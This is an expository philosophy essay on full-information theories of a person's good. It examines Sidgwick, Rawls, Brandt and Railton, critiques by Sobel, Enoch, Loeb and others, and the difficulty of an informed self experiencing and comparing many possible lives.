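# Full-information theories of the good and information that changes the person informed

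## What full-information theories say

Full-information theories hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want for herself if she were fully informed, whatever she wants now. "Good" here means her own well-being, or how well her life goes for her, as distinct from what morality asks of her or what would benefit the world. These theories are a kind of desire theory, on which a person does well by getting what she wants. John Stuart Mill helped to inspire them with his test of competent judges, under which, if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, that one does more for her well-being. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi, John Rawls and R. M. Hare among the philosophers who later elaborated or endorsed the idea. It still has defenders, such as Fumagalli, in *A Defence of Informed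 Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Since the late 1980s, some critics have doubted that anyone could take in full information and remain a single person able to judge.

### Why informed desires look like the better guide

The simplest desire theory says that a person benefits whenever she gets something she wants. It implies that a thirsty woman who mistakes a glass of bleach for water would benefit from drinking it. One repair is to count only the things people want for their own sake, which excludes the drink because she wants it only to quench her thirst. But this does not solve every case. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) imagines himself craving a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants to eat the pie for its own sake, but it will make him ill. It is natural to think he would not want it if he knew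 this.

Ignorance can also keep a person from wanting what would suit her, so her actual desires may not reflect what would benefit her. Sobel's example is someone who would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and has no desire to. Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* gives the example of Dave, who doesn't want a cat because he doesn't know that he would love having one.

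Cases like these do not quite force a desire theorist to turn to informed desires. Heathwood himself prefers to leave the simple theory alone. The pie, he argues, really is good in itself for the man who craves it, and it is bad for him on the whole because eating it frustrates so many of his other desires: not to feel sick, to go on a hike. His reply has the advantage that it does not rest on a guess about psychology, namely that the craving would vanish once the man knew about the allergy. (Plenty of people know exactly what a third drink will do to them.)

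The appeal of full information must therefore come from something other than the counterexamples. Loeb (1995) thinks the theories have survived a good deal of criticism because they seem to honour two strong intuitions at once. The first is that a person's good must connect with what motivates her, so that nothing counts as good for her if it wouldn't motivate her however well she understood it. Philosophers call this requirement internalism about a person's good. The second is that motives based on better information are improvements on motives based on worse. A theory that looked only at actual desires would satisfy the first intuition but not the second, while a list of things that are good for everybody, whether or not they want them, would fail to satisfy the first. Full-information theories seem to satisfy both, because the desires that count are the person's own and are also well informed.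 Loeb concludes that no single theory can satisfy both.

The two intuitions are in tension, and David Enoch's article *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel sets out to answer, shows how. Enoch compares desires to a watch. People clean a watch and change its battery because they want it to show the right time, which does not depend on the watch. If the position of the hands determined the time, nobody would have that reason to clean the watch, since any reading would be correct. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear what better-informed desires would get right. Someone who insists on improving them seems to believe already that the good is independent of desire.

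Sobel answers that there is a fact to get right, but it is about what the option would be like, not about its value. He imagines a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between flavours, and they vary the order so that the lingering taste of toothpaste does not spoil whichever comes first. They have no prior view of which flavour ought to win. Similarly, the woman who wants the glass on the table wants it as she falsely imagines it, and information makes her desires into desires for things as they are. This seems to me the best reason anyone has given for looking to informed desires, but Sobel himself says that an idealization loses this rationale if it cannot give the person an accurate forecast of her options.

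### Four formulations

Every version of the theory distinguishes two selves. The *actual self* is the person as she is, with her present beliefs and concerns. The *informed self* is the hypothetical version of her who has the full information. The *idealization* specifies how the informed self differs from the actual self, for example in what she knows, how vividly she grasps it or how well she reasons. Terminology varies by author. Shemmer (2011) uses the term "fully informed self" in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, and Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, groups the theories of Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Peter Railton as "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

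Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, considered identifying a person's good with what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to attain it. This improves only her foresight, but an emotional forecast is already demanding. If she were considering a career in medicine, she would have to foresee how the long nights feel as well as know that the career brings them. Sidgwick did not in the end adopt this view of the good, as Heathwood points out, but later writers took it over from him.

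In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls moved from single desires to whole lives. For him, a person's good depends on her most rational long-term plan of life, which is the plan she would choose if she knew the relevant facts and reflected carefully on "what it would be like to carry out these plans". Rawls idealizes her knowledge and deliberation but keeps some of her present make-up as the standard of success, since the best plan is the one that would best realize her "more fundamental desires".

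In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt asked which desires survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Murphy (1999) observes that Brandt requires knowledge only of "established facts", whereas Sidgwick and Railton appeal to perfect or full information. Brandt is more specific about the method. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant information vividly to mind. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, who should ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after such treatment.

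Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, idealizes the most. He imagines an actual individual, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full, vivid knowledge of his body, psychology, circumstances and history, and of the laws of nature that govern them. This idealized individual, A+, never errs in fitting means to ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition, rather than what A+ wants. Murphy notes that among Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton, only Railton makes the test depend on second-order desires, that is, desires about what to want.

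### Wanting for oneself and wanting for the actual self

Railton's extra step avoids a problem about the value of information. Suppose a woman wants to see a film this evening. Looking up the times would plainly be good for her, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up. If her good consisted in whatever her informed self wanted for itself, then neither looking up the times nor learning anything else would do her any good. Railton makes the general point that A+, the fully informed version of A, presumably wants no more information, because there is none left to get, but may well want A to have more.

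James Griffin's caviar example, which Heathwood discusses, shows the same difficulty with tastes. Griffin grants that if he came to appreciate every possible object of desire, he would want many things he does not want now. But giving him caviar today, before he has learned to like it, would not benefit him. His informed self may want to eat caviar but sensibly not want it given to someone who would find it disgusting.

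Philosophers call the underlying mistake the conditional fallacy, and the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Railton's theory as an attempt to avoid it. The fallacy is to define a fact by what would be true under some condition, when meeting that condition would change the fact. Full information would remove the woman's ignorance, which was what made looking up the times worthwhile for her. In Railton's theory, the fully informed self judges what is good for the actual, uninformed self in her own situation.

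Railton illustrates the account with Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable abroad and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which tourists often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would unsettle his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Plenty of clear fluid would soon make him well and even ease his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus, his informed self, knows all this, as well as how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and what would happen if the dehydration continued. Setting aside what he would like to drink himself, Lonnie-Plus considers being in Lonnie's place. He might then come to want that, in that place, he would want clear liquids, or at least act as if he did. Clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, although he does not want them. In Railton's short version, a person's good is "what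 he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same condition but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Both men acted on their wants, so the difference must lie in how well those wants matched their interests. Railton takes this to show that the notion of a person's good helps explain such differences and is more than a label for approval.

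For Railton, Lonnie has an interest in clear fluids because of facts about Lonnie: his constitution, his tastes and his capacity to acquire new ones, and the effects of the available drinks. What Lonnie-Plus would want follows from those facts and does not create them. Railton compares a fully informed physicist who puts the chance of a certain rate of radioactive decay at one in five. The laws of physics fix that chance, and the physicist's estimate follows from them. On this reading the informed self is like an instrument that measures what suits the actual self, and an instrument may disturb what it measures. Railton raises this worry in a footnote, where he notes that giving someone all that information may change his psychology in ways that alter the interests one hoped to observe. He thinks the risk calls for caution but is not a sufficient ground for scepticism.

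The Lonnie case gives little reason to worry that information changes the person informed. A doctor could tell Lonnie everything that matters about milk and dehydration in a minute, and he would still want to feel better, as he did before. The case is therefore weak evidence for the theory's larger claim that the same procedure settles which career, marriage or whole plan of life is best for someone.

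### A person's good and her reasons

Theories of reasons for action often have a similar structure. Bernard Williams ties a person's reasons to what could motivate her if she deliberated soundly and without false beliefs. But a person can have a reason to do something that isn't good for her. A woman who knew all the facts might want her actual self to give a kidney to a stranger. That may well give her a reason to do it, but it does not follow that the operation is good for her; if it did, informed self-sacrifice would be impossible. Sobel suggests, as a natural view, that a person's well-being supplies an important part of her reasons, but not all of them. A full-information theory of her good must therefore count only some of her informed desires, and Rosati notes that proponents do restrict them this way. Sobel concedes that saying exactly which desires count has proved difficult. The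 objections of 1994 and 1995 concern the informed self who has these desires, and do not depend on which of them count.

### Where the construction comes under strain

Railton sketched how one might get from A to A+. People can often say how a small change in belief would change a person's desires. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change could then be a series of small ones, continued until nothing remained to learn. The sketch works only if the order of the changes does not affect the result, a condition Railton called "a big 'if'".

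Critics challenged assumptions of this kind. J. David Velleman criticized Brandt's version in 1988, Sobel published *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* in July 1994, Rosati followed in January 1995, and Loeb published his article the same year. Their arguments differ in detail but can be arranged in a sequence. To compare the lives open to her, a person needs more than facts about their length and income. She needs to know what each would be like to lead, as Sidgwick and Rawls both said. For some lives no description will give her that knowledge, and she would have to live them or undergo something equivalent. But a life changes whoever lives it, and a woman who has been a nun may no longer be able to learn what it is like to be a soldier who never was one. She might live the lives one after another and remember them all, or forget each before the next begins and recover the memories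 at the end. Either way, it is doubtful that she would become a single judge, with one set of concerns, who could weigh the lives against each other. Even if she did, that judge would have so little in common with the woman who reached for the glass that the woman could fairly ask why this stranger's preferences should settle what is good for her.

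## Deciding what the person must know, and in what form

Lonnie, the homesick traveller who craved milk, needed only a few facts. A woman deciding whether to enter a convent would need more. Full-information theorists disagree about which facts she would need, and whether she could just read them or would have to picture them or spend a few years in the convent. This is partly because they disagree about why information matters.

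### What the information is for

As Sobel explains, Enoch uses his watch example to pose a dilemma for subjectivism, the view that a person's desires make things good for her. A subjectivist has an obvious reason to count a person's actual desires, but then she must accept absurd conclusions, such as that drinking the bleach benefits a person who wants to drink it. Counting informed desires instead gives better results, but if the watch is a fair comparison, she can justify the change only by giving up subjectivism.

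Enoch considers other justifications the theorist might offer. One is that the theory gives better results. He replies that people could contrive any number of theories that give the right results, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another is the philosopher David Lewis's observation that people who are unsure whether something would suit them try to imagine it more fully, and then trust their desires more. Enoch accepts that people do this, but he thinks they do it because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that the value is already there and that imagination helps them see it. The one defence he leaves open is that ordinary thinking about value is confused and the theory is a tidier replacement for it. Sobel remarks that this is a large exception, because Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams all offered their theories in that spirit.

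Sobel also rejects the suspicion that theorists chose informed desires in order to rig the results. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want, and a theorist who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose a method whose results are so hard to know.

His own justification is that information lets a person want the option as it really is. He thinks this also explains what people mean when they say, after a disappointment, that they never "really" wanted the thing. On his view, desires belong together because they would survive an accurate view of their objects, whether or not they match our intuitions about what benefits people.

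Railton wanted a person's good to be something that engages her, and Enoch's further argument for staying with actual desires is that only they can secure that connection. Sobel finds this hard to believe. If a woman would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, the flavour already suits her, even if she doesn't want it now. Travellers ask local people where to eat, and it would be very odd for a traveller to refuse to ask because the desires she would form on hearing the answer seemed alien to her. A rule that counts all of a person's actual desires must also count the ones she disowns, such as a craving she is trying to get rid of.

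Sobel's ice cream tasting is less decisive than it looks. He considers the objection that the taster wanted a flavour she would enjoy all along, so the tasting only tells her how to get it and leaves her basic desires unchanged. Donald Hubin's theory is of this kind. It counts only what people actually want for its own sake, and it treats disappointment as a sign that the person never had such a desire for what she got. Sobel grants that this might give results as good as those of a theory of informed desires. He answers that Enoch cannot use it, because Enoch thinks Hubin must justify ignoring people's other desires, just as the idealizer must justify improving them. That is a fair answer to Enoch, but it does not refute Hubin's theory, which can deal with the ice cream and the bleach without an informed self.

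The informed self is therefore most useful where knowing more would change what a person wants for its own sake. Suppose a woman has no interest in scholarship but would come to love it after several years of study, and not because it served some taste she already had. Hubin's theory has trouble explaining why scholarship might be good for her now. But the ice cream tasting is a poor model for this case. The testers assume that the taster's preferences stay the same and that only a lingering flavour could mislead her, so cleansing her palate is enough. Years of study would change the woman's preferences, and nobody knows how to undo that.

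Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, did not accept Sobel's defence, but it does give some guidance about what to tell the person. If the aim is for her to want the option as it is, true sentences about it may not be enough. Sobel says that the relevant facts include "an accurate phenomenological impression" of the option, meaning how it would feel from the inside. A woman who knows that nuns rise before dawn to pray still lacks something she needs in order to want, or not want, the life nuns actually lead.

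The same aim makes much information unnecessary. Williams asks only that a person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she have perfectly accurate powers of imagination. Sobel takes these modest requirements to show that they cared about an accurate sense of the options, not complete knowledge. He does mention a Humean rationale for requiring complete knowledge. A follower of Hume might say that reason discovers what is true and false, and that desires are neither, so reason can influence them only through beliefs. A person's desires would then be most rational when she knew all the facts, and every extra truth would make her informed self a better judge, however remote it was from her choice. Sobel sets this rationale aside because it is not what most defenders of the theory had in mind. On his view, a truth helps only if it gives her a better view of one of her options.

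### How much she must know

Shemmer traces how philosophers came to require more and more of the informed person. The simplest version of the theory informs her only about the thing she wants and what would follow from getting it. Critics say that she must also know about the alternatives, though Shemmer is not sure they are right. They may not be, if the question is only whether that one thing would be good for her. But if the theory is supposed to say which life is best for her, as Rawls hoped, she has to know about more than one life. She also needs the capacity to understand what she learns. In the final version, the informed self has full information about every life open to her. Rosati describes this ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that would include a woman's outlook as the person she would become in a religious life and her outlooks as the people she would become in various secular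 ones.

Brandt requires much less knowledge than Railton, whose informed self also knows what nobody has discovered yet. As Velleman reports, Brandt's person draws on the propositions "accepted by the science of [his] day", factual claims supported by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. The person also uses only those items that would have a specific effect on his desires, which presumably rules out news so gloomy that it would dampen all his desires at once.

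Loeb argues that neither choice is satisfactory. If the standard depends on the science of the person's day, then what is good for her implausibly depends on when she lives. Suppose a sailor has scurvy and hates lemons, and nobody yet knows that lemons cure scurvy. He would still refuse them after studying all the science of his day. A sailor two centuries later, with the same illness and the same dislike, would want them after doing the same. On Brandt's standard the lemons might be good only for the second sailor, although they would cure both men. The restriction to public evidence causes a similar problem. If a man has hidden his debts so well that no evidence of them remains, his fiancée will still want to marry him after reviewing all the evidence, even though the marriage may ruin her.

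Brandt could reply that he was defining rational desire, and that what it is rational to want does depend on the evidence available. That seems right about rationality, since it would be unfair to call the first sailor irrational. But people also discover that something had been bad for them for years, as asbestos workers did, and they don't think it became bad on the day the research appeared. A definition of a person's good has to allow for such discoveries, and Brandt's does so only with difficulty.

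Loeb objects to the obvious remedy, removing the limit, because nobody could then learn enough. Following one possible life in full detail, at the pace of living it, would take a lifetime, and a young woman has many possible lives. A summary would be quicker, but nobody can be sure in advance that the details it omits would not have changed her mind.

Railton avoids this problem by giving the informed self unlimited powers of thought, so that she learns instantly. But her mind is then no longer much like a human one. Murphy quotes Sobel's worry that the limitations this removes play a part in "shaping our capacity to value in the ways that we do". Someone who knew how every conversation would end might not want conversation for the reasons people want it now. Also, our evidence about how desires respond to information comes from people with ordinary memories and attention, so it may tell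 us little about what someone would want after learning everything at once.

A middle course between Brandt's standard and Railton's would have the informed self know every truth that bears on her options, whether or not anyone has discovered it, and nothing else. Sobel's account of what the information is for supports this standard. The standard also solves the problem of the sailors, since the truth about lemons bears on their choice in any century. It keeps the amount of information small in simple cases like Lonnie's, but reduces it much less when the options are whole lives, because almost everything that happens in a life bears on whether to lead it. Some philosophers have taken this as a reason to build theories on limited information from the start.

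### Cognitive psychotherapy, step by step

Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, which no clinic offers as a treatment, is the most detailed account of how a person should use the information once she has it. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt studied the therapies of his time and noticed that many of them changed what patients did partly by confronting them with facts. Brandt inferred that the facts had changed the patients' desires, and he kept only the confrontation with facts in his own procedure.

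Brandt's method starts from a desire for something, or an aversion to it, for its own sake. He tests for this by asking whether the attitude would persist if the person put the likely consequences out of her mind. Suppose a man learned contempt for manual work from his father as a child, and still feels it when he sets aside questions of pay and prospects. He gathers the available information that might affect this contempt, such as what carpenters do all day and how satisfied they are with their work. He then represents the information to himself repeatedly, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Repetition makes sense if the contempt is a habit of feeling, since people rarely lose a habit after hearing one good argument.

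Brandt also says that the man must not rely on the prestige of a therapist, on evaluative language, on rewards or punishments, or on artificially induced states such as relaxation. Any of these could change what he wants by bringing in somebody else's values, and Brandt wanted only facts and logic to change it. The contempt is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would not. Any new desire that the process would produce is also rational.

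Sennett notices that Brandt's account does not allow for desires that are neither rational nor irrational. He suggests a division that many people would find more natural, in which desires the process would weaken or remove are irrational, those it would create or strengthen are rational, and those it would not affect are non-rational. Brandt gives no argument against this division, and the choice matters a good deal because some desires do not respond to information at all.

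Brandt acknowledged that people sometimes learn a desire so firmly in early life that nothing can extinguish it, and he accepted that such a desire counts as rational on his definition. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. On that definition, a man who eats compulsively and fully understands the danger would have a rational desire to go on eating. So would an alcoholic who still wants to drink after his family has left him and he has lost his job and his friends. Sennett regards the reply that neither man fully appreciates the facts as speculation or as assuming what Brandt needs to prove. The alcoholic has seen the consequences at first hand, so he could hardly have more vivid information about them.

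These cases count heavily against Brandt if a desire that survives exposure to the facts is supposed to be a guide to a person's good. They count less against Railton, who asks what the fully informed alcoholic would want his actual self to want. A man can crave a drink while wishing that he didn't, but full information doesn't guarantee that the informed self will have that wish.

Sennett raises the more general problem that Brandt's procedure considers only whether a desire changes after a person faces the facts, not whether the facts give her any reason to change it. Information can affect desires in many ways, some of which look more like side effects than learning.

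### Different media and distorting vividness

When Brandt asks for facts in "an ideally vivid way", he assumes that there is one best way of presenting them. Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts move people differently in different media. A woman thinking of becoming a surgeon could read the figures on hours, salaries and patient deaths, watch an accurate film of a long operation, or read a scrupulously true memoir. The figures might leave her unmoved, the film might put her off and the memoir might inspire her. She would learn nothing false from any of them, so it is unclear which reaction is the informed one.

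Choosing the most powerful presentation would not help, because the film and the memoir are both powerful and would influence her in opposite ways. She could use all of them, but then her reaction might depend on their order and on how long she spent with each. Velleman's point also suggests that Brandt's list of forbidden influences is too short. Brandt excludes evaluative language so that nobody can slip values in among the facts, but a film-maker can do that just by choosing where to point the camera and for how long.

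Sobel's account suggests a better answer. If the aim is to show the option as it is, the right medium is the one closest to what the person would experience. A film of the operation from the surgeon's position would be better than one from the gallery, and a month in theatre would be better than either. Accuracy is a better standard than vividness, but some important facts have no particular feel. If two patients in a hundred die in a certain operation, no experience in a single working day corresponds to that figure. If the woman pictures one of the deaths in detail, she will probably give the risk too much weight, and if she only reads the figure, she may give it too little.

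Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), pressed a related objection with cases in which vivid awareness distorts desire. A woman at dinner with friends might vividly picture what is happening in everyone's stomach. Everything she pictures is true, and she may well lose her appetite, but it would be strange to conclude that the dinner was not good for her. Similarly, an honest official who turns down a bribe might know what the money would buy but not dwell on it. If he pictured the new house in full detail, with his children running about in the garden, he might give in. Few people would say that the detailed picture had shown him what he really wanted.

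Sobel can handle the dinner case. The diner will never experience what goes on in her friends' stomachs, so an accurate impression of the evening would leave it out. The official's case is harder, because the house and the garden are part of what he would get. One could require him to picture the bribe's bad consequences just as vividly. He can imagine the trial and the disgrace, but the harm to the public may be a tiny loss to each of a million strangers, and nobody can picture that as clearly as a garden. Correcting for the difference would require deciding how vivid each fact should be, and therefore how much each fact matters. The theory was supposed to derive what matters to a person's good from her reactions to the facts, so it cannot select those reactions by first deciding what matters.

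This does not show that vividness always misleads. A man who has thought of war as an adventure may learn something from footage of a field hospital, and if he then loses his wish to enlist, most people would say he had come to see war more accurately. The difference between him and the official seems to be that his earlier picture was wrong, while the official had made no mistake. So vivid presentation seems most clearly helpful when it corrects a false impression, and it seems to need a separate defence when it affects someone who already had the facts right.

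### Whether reports are enough

Philosophers have mostly asked for vividness because they wanted a substitute for experience, and some doubt that any substitute will do. A person gets information by report from descriptions of a life, and information by experience from living that life or something equivalent. Shemmer illustrates the difference with a choice between two films. Someone could know and understand everything about their plots, but he says she would have to see the films to know what effect each would have on her.

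In his 1994 article, Sobel argued that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them. A description of an experience seems to work by drawing on what the listener has already felt. Someone who has had toothache can make good sense of a description of earache. But if she has never felt anything like religious devotion, she may understand very little of a devout person's description of it, however honest and detailed it is.

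The usual model for this gap is the philosopher Frank Jackson's 1982 story of Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. There she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, it seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red, although she already had all the information anyone could have given her in the room.

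Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, a view he later gave up. Sobel's claim does not depend on that conclusion. Lewis denied that Mary learns a new fact and thought she gains abilities instead, such as the ability to imagine and recognise red. Even if Lewis is right, a person without those abilities can't form an accurate impression of a painter's life, which is all Sobel's claim requires. L. A. Paul later applied the same idea to ordinary decisions, such as whether to have a child, in *Transformative Experience* (2014).

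In his doctoral thesis, *Development and Defense of a Desire-satisfaction Conception of Well-being* (2006), Anton Tupa rejects the claim. He argues that propositional knowledge (knowledge that something is the case) is enough for the informed self to assess a life perfectly well without taking up the point of view of the person who leads it. He finds it hard to see how knowing what something is like could be evaluative in any important sense. He also thinks that Sobel's standard of perfection is too high, since even our most reliable everyday judgements fall short of it.

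We can test this reply with Mary's case. Suppose that, while still in her room, she has to choose a colour for her future house. She knows how her brain and mood would respond to each colour, so she works out that red walls would make her happiest. She chooses red, and she is right. This supports Tupa, because she needed only propositional knowledge to choose well. But Mary has no taste in colours yet. She chose red by predicting what she would like after seeing it, so her choice relies on the preferences she would have after the experience. Reports may therefore be enough to find out what is good for someone. It is less clear that they are enough for a theory on which the informed person's own wants make it good, because the wants that Mary relies on here are those of her experienced self.

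Tupa's position is stronger for parts of life that are not mainly a matter of feeling. A woman may want her children to outlive her, or want to finish a dictionary that scholars will use for a century, and a description is enough for her to want these things. How much she can learn from reports about the value of a life depends on how much of that value lies in how it feels to live it. People who believe that nearly all of it does will have to require that she experience the life herself. Sidgwick and Rawls did not go that far, but if Sobel is right, even the foresight they required would involve living some of the lives.

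The practice of convents seems to fit Sobel's view. They require a woman to live by the rules of the house as a novice for a year or more before she takes vows, rather than admitting her on the basis of what she has read. A novice knows far more about the life than a reader does, but she knows it as someone who can still leave, and it may feel quite different to a woman who has been a nun for thirty years. To compare the convent with the army from the inside, a woman would need more than a few months in each. She would have to live out both lives and still be able to judge between them.

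## Giving one mind the experience of many lives

Living two lives does not by itself enable a person to compare them. In his 1994 article, Sobel allows that an informed self might live as many lives as she needs to, and asks whether she could then have an accurate view of all of them. He concludes that the full-information approach is "unworkable".

1. The informed self's preferences settle what is good for a person only if the informed self has an accurate view of every life open to that person.
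2. For some of those lives no description gives an accurate view, so the informed self must live them.
3. While she lives the later ones, she either remembers the earlier ones or does not.
4. If she remembers them, she cannot live some of the later lives as the actual person would.
5. If she forgets them and recovers all the memories at the end, she looks back on every life from one final outlook, and she may misjudge lives that she valued from a different one.
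6. Either way she lacks an accurate view of some lives, and her preferences do not settle what is good for the person.

Anyone who agrees with Tupa that descriptions are enough will reject the second step and can ignore the rest. The third step leaves out the possibility of giving each life to a separate copy of the person. Each copy would then have lived only one life, so none could compare the lives from experience, and the copies might well disagree.

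### Remembering one life while living the next

In the serial model, the informed self lives the possible lives one after another and remembers them all. But some lives are the way they are partly because the person living them doesn't know the alternatives.

An eighteen-year-old woman might have two lives open to her. In one, she enters a convent near the village where she grew up, having seen little of the world, and stays there until she dies at eighty. Much of her peace comes from never having wanted anything the convent lacks. In the other, she joins the army, sees fighting, loses two friends, and leaves after twenty years to run a garage.

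If she lives the army life first, she enters the convent at eighteen with memories of gunfire and of the men she slept with. The silence may feel like a rest or a punishment, but a girl from the village would feel neither. She also grieves for two friends who, in this life, are alive and have never met her. If she lives the convent life first, she arrives at the barracks remembering sixty-two years of prayer, and the first time she shoots at someone she does so with a nun's conscience. She is also less frightened of dying than the other recruits, because she remembers dying in the convent infirmary and finding that another life followed.

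If she lives the army life first, she compares it with a veteran's life in a convent, and if she lives the convent life first, she compares it with a former nun's life in the army. Either way, she isn't comparing the two lives that were open to her at eighteen. Her preference might also depend on the order. If the second life always came as a relief from the first, she would prefer whichever life came second, and the theory gives no reason to trust one result over the other.

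The serial model distorts ordinary lives as well as the few lived in such ignorance of the alternatives, because the memory of having died would alter almost any life. A mountaineer who expected to wake up in another life after a fatal fall would not be taking the same risk as other mountaineers, and a patient with the same expectation would not experience a fatal diagnosis as other patients do.

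Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, rejects the serial model for a similar reason, although he thinks the general idea of living many lives is sound. If 1963 falls within each of a man's possible lives, he will hear of John F. Kennedy's assassination in every life in which it happens, but it will affect him as fresh news only the first time. In the later lives he will have known for decades that it was coming.

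The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of lives. Two lives allow two orders, three allow six, and ten allow 3,628,800 (10 × 9 × 8 × ... × 1). Whatever the order, only the first life is free of memories of the others. If it matters which lives came earlier and in what order, each of the ten lives has 986,410 possible versions, and only one of these, the one with no earlier lives, is the life as the actual person would lead it. Ten is also a small number of lives, since a woman who faces ten successive yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible lives. Railton's condition that the order must not matter can clearly fail here.

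Trying every order would not help, because she would begin the second sequence remembering the first.

The serial model does work for some comparisons. A man who taught for ten years and then became an accountant can usually say which job he preferred, and few people would dismiss his opinion because he had been a teacher first. His memories of teaching probably changed his experience of accountancy a little, but not enough to matter. So the fourth step of the argument holds only for some lives. That is enough to show that the serial model can't rank every life open to a person, but it gives no reason to distrust people who have tried two careers.

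### Forgetting each life and remembering them all at the end

Sobel thinks the most plausible remedy is amnesia. Before each life, a procedure removes the informed self's memories of the others, so that she enters the convent knowing no more than the actual woman would. When she dies, the procedure removes her memory of the convent, and she joins the army as an ordinary recruit. After the last life, all the memories return and she compares the lives.

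This solves the problem of order while she is living the lives, since each seems to her to be the only one. Amnesia also answers Loeb's objection that repetition can affect a person's reactions by making her bored, bitter or indifferent. Campbell replies that someone who has forgotten the earlier occasions will experience each repetition exactly as she did the first. People may also overestimate how dull repetition is. In three of the seven studies in O'Brien's *Enjoy It Again* (2019), participants visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again, and the predictions were too low. But these activities were short, so the studies are a poor guide to how someone would feel about living through childhood many times.

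Campbell compares the amnesia model to dreaming. A dreamer takes the dream for reality while it lasts, and on waking she remembers it and can tell it apart from her waking life. In the process he calls "perspective-hopping", the informed self can enter any life at will, as often as she likes, and while she is there she doesn't know that she has lived any other. She also needs a better memory than anyone has, because people remembering an experience tend to give too much weight to its best and worst moments and its ending. She must recall how each moment felt at the time, whatever she came to think of it later.

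The dream comparison also shows what can go wrong. Someone who wakes from a nightmare about missing an exam may laugh at it because she now knows she left school years ago. She remembers being frightened but no longer sees anything to be frightened of.

Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike having lived it, if the person remembering has a different outlook from the person who lived it. Normally a woman's outlook changes as her memories build up, so at seventy she remembers being twenty after fifty years of gradual adjustment. The informed self recovers whole lives at once. When her memories of the convent return, she also remembers the army and perhaps, from some third life, losing her faith. She recalls feeling at morning prayer that God was near. If she is now sure that nobody was there, she remembers those mornings as a mistake, which is not how the nun experienced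 them.

Actual people misremember themselves in a similar way. Augustine was a bishop in his forties when he wrote the *Confessions*, where he recalls stealing pears with some other boys when he was sixteen. He concludes that he loved the wickedness itself. He may remember the theft accurately, but the boy probably felt nothing like the bishop's horror at it.

Gerald Beaulieu is more optimistic about memory. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), he defends full-information theories against Rosati, arguing in part that a person with enough memory can appreciate outlooks she doesn't share. This has some merit. A man who no longer fears the dark can remember the fear well enough to leave a light on for his son. A person with a perfect memory would do still better, because she would keep the details most people forget.

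But more detail would not always be enough. The informed self could remember every word of the nun's morning prayers, and the warmth she felt, and still not value those mornings as the nun did, because the nun valued them as time with God. The man who leaves the light on needs to know only how strong the fear was, but to want the nun's life as she wanted it, the informed self would also have to share some of her beliefs. Beaulieu's defence therefore seems sound if the informed self only has to report how strongly she felt in each life, but much weaker if she has to decide which life she wants.

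### Comparing how the lives felt

Campbell's solution is to ask the informed self only how satisfying the lives were. For him, *satisfaction* is how good or bad a person feels on the whole at a given moment, and a life's satisfaction depends on that of its moments. The informed self compares the lives two at a time, reliving them as often as she needs to. The more satisfying life gets two points and the other gets none. If she still can't confidently tell which was more satisfying, each gets one point.

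He needs a scoring system because judgements of rough equality can conflict. Suppose she can't tell whether life X was more satisfying than life Y, or Y more satisfying than life Z, but is sure that X was more satisfying than Z. If she treated "too close to call" as "equal", X and Z would have to be equal too, contradicting her judgement. The scoring system gives X three points, Y two and Z one, so the ranking is X, Y, Z. Ten lives require 45 comparisons, which she can make in any order.

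Campbell argues that an informed self would find it easier to compare lives than an actual person finds it to compare ice creams, which is supposed to be the easy case. Someone who tastes thirty-one flavours may have forgotten the fifth by the end. She can't repeat the experience exactly, because she is fuller than she was the first time. A name such as Calorie Lover's Chocolate might also put her off a flavour she would otherwise have liked. The informed self has none of these problems, because she can return to the same experience, in the same state, as many times as she likes.

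Campbell also expects different judges to agree. He thinks the satisfaction is already in each experience and the judge only has to notice it, so a stranger who relived the same lives should produce roughly the same ranking. Even a laboratory rat might be able to compare two experiences by pressing levers. If he is right, it doesn't matter much which version of the woman does the judging. The outlook she ends up with also matters less, because a judge who thinks prayer is a waste of time can still report that she felt happier in the convent.

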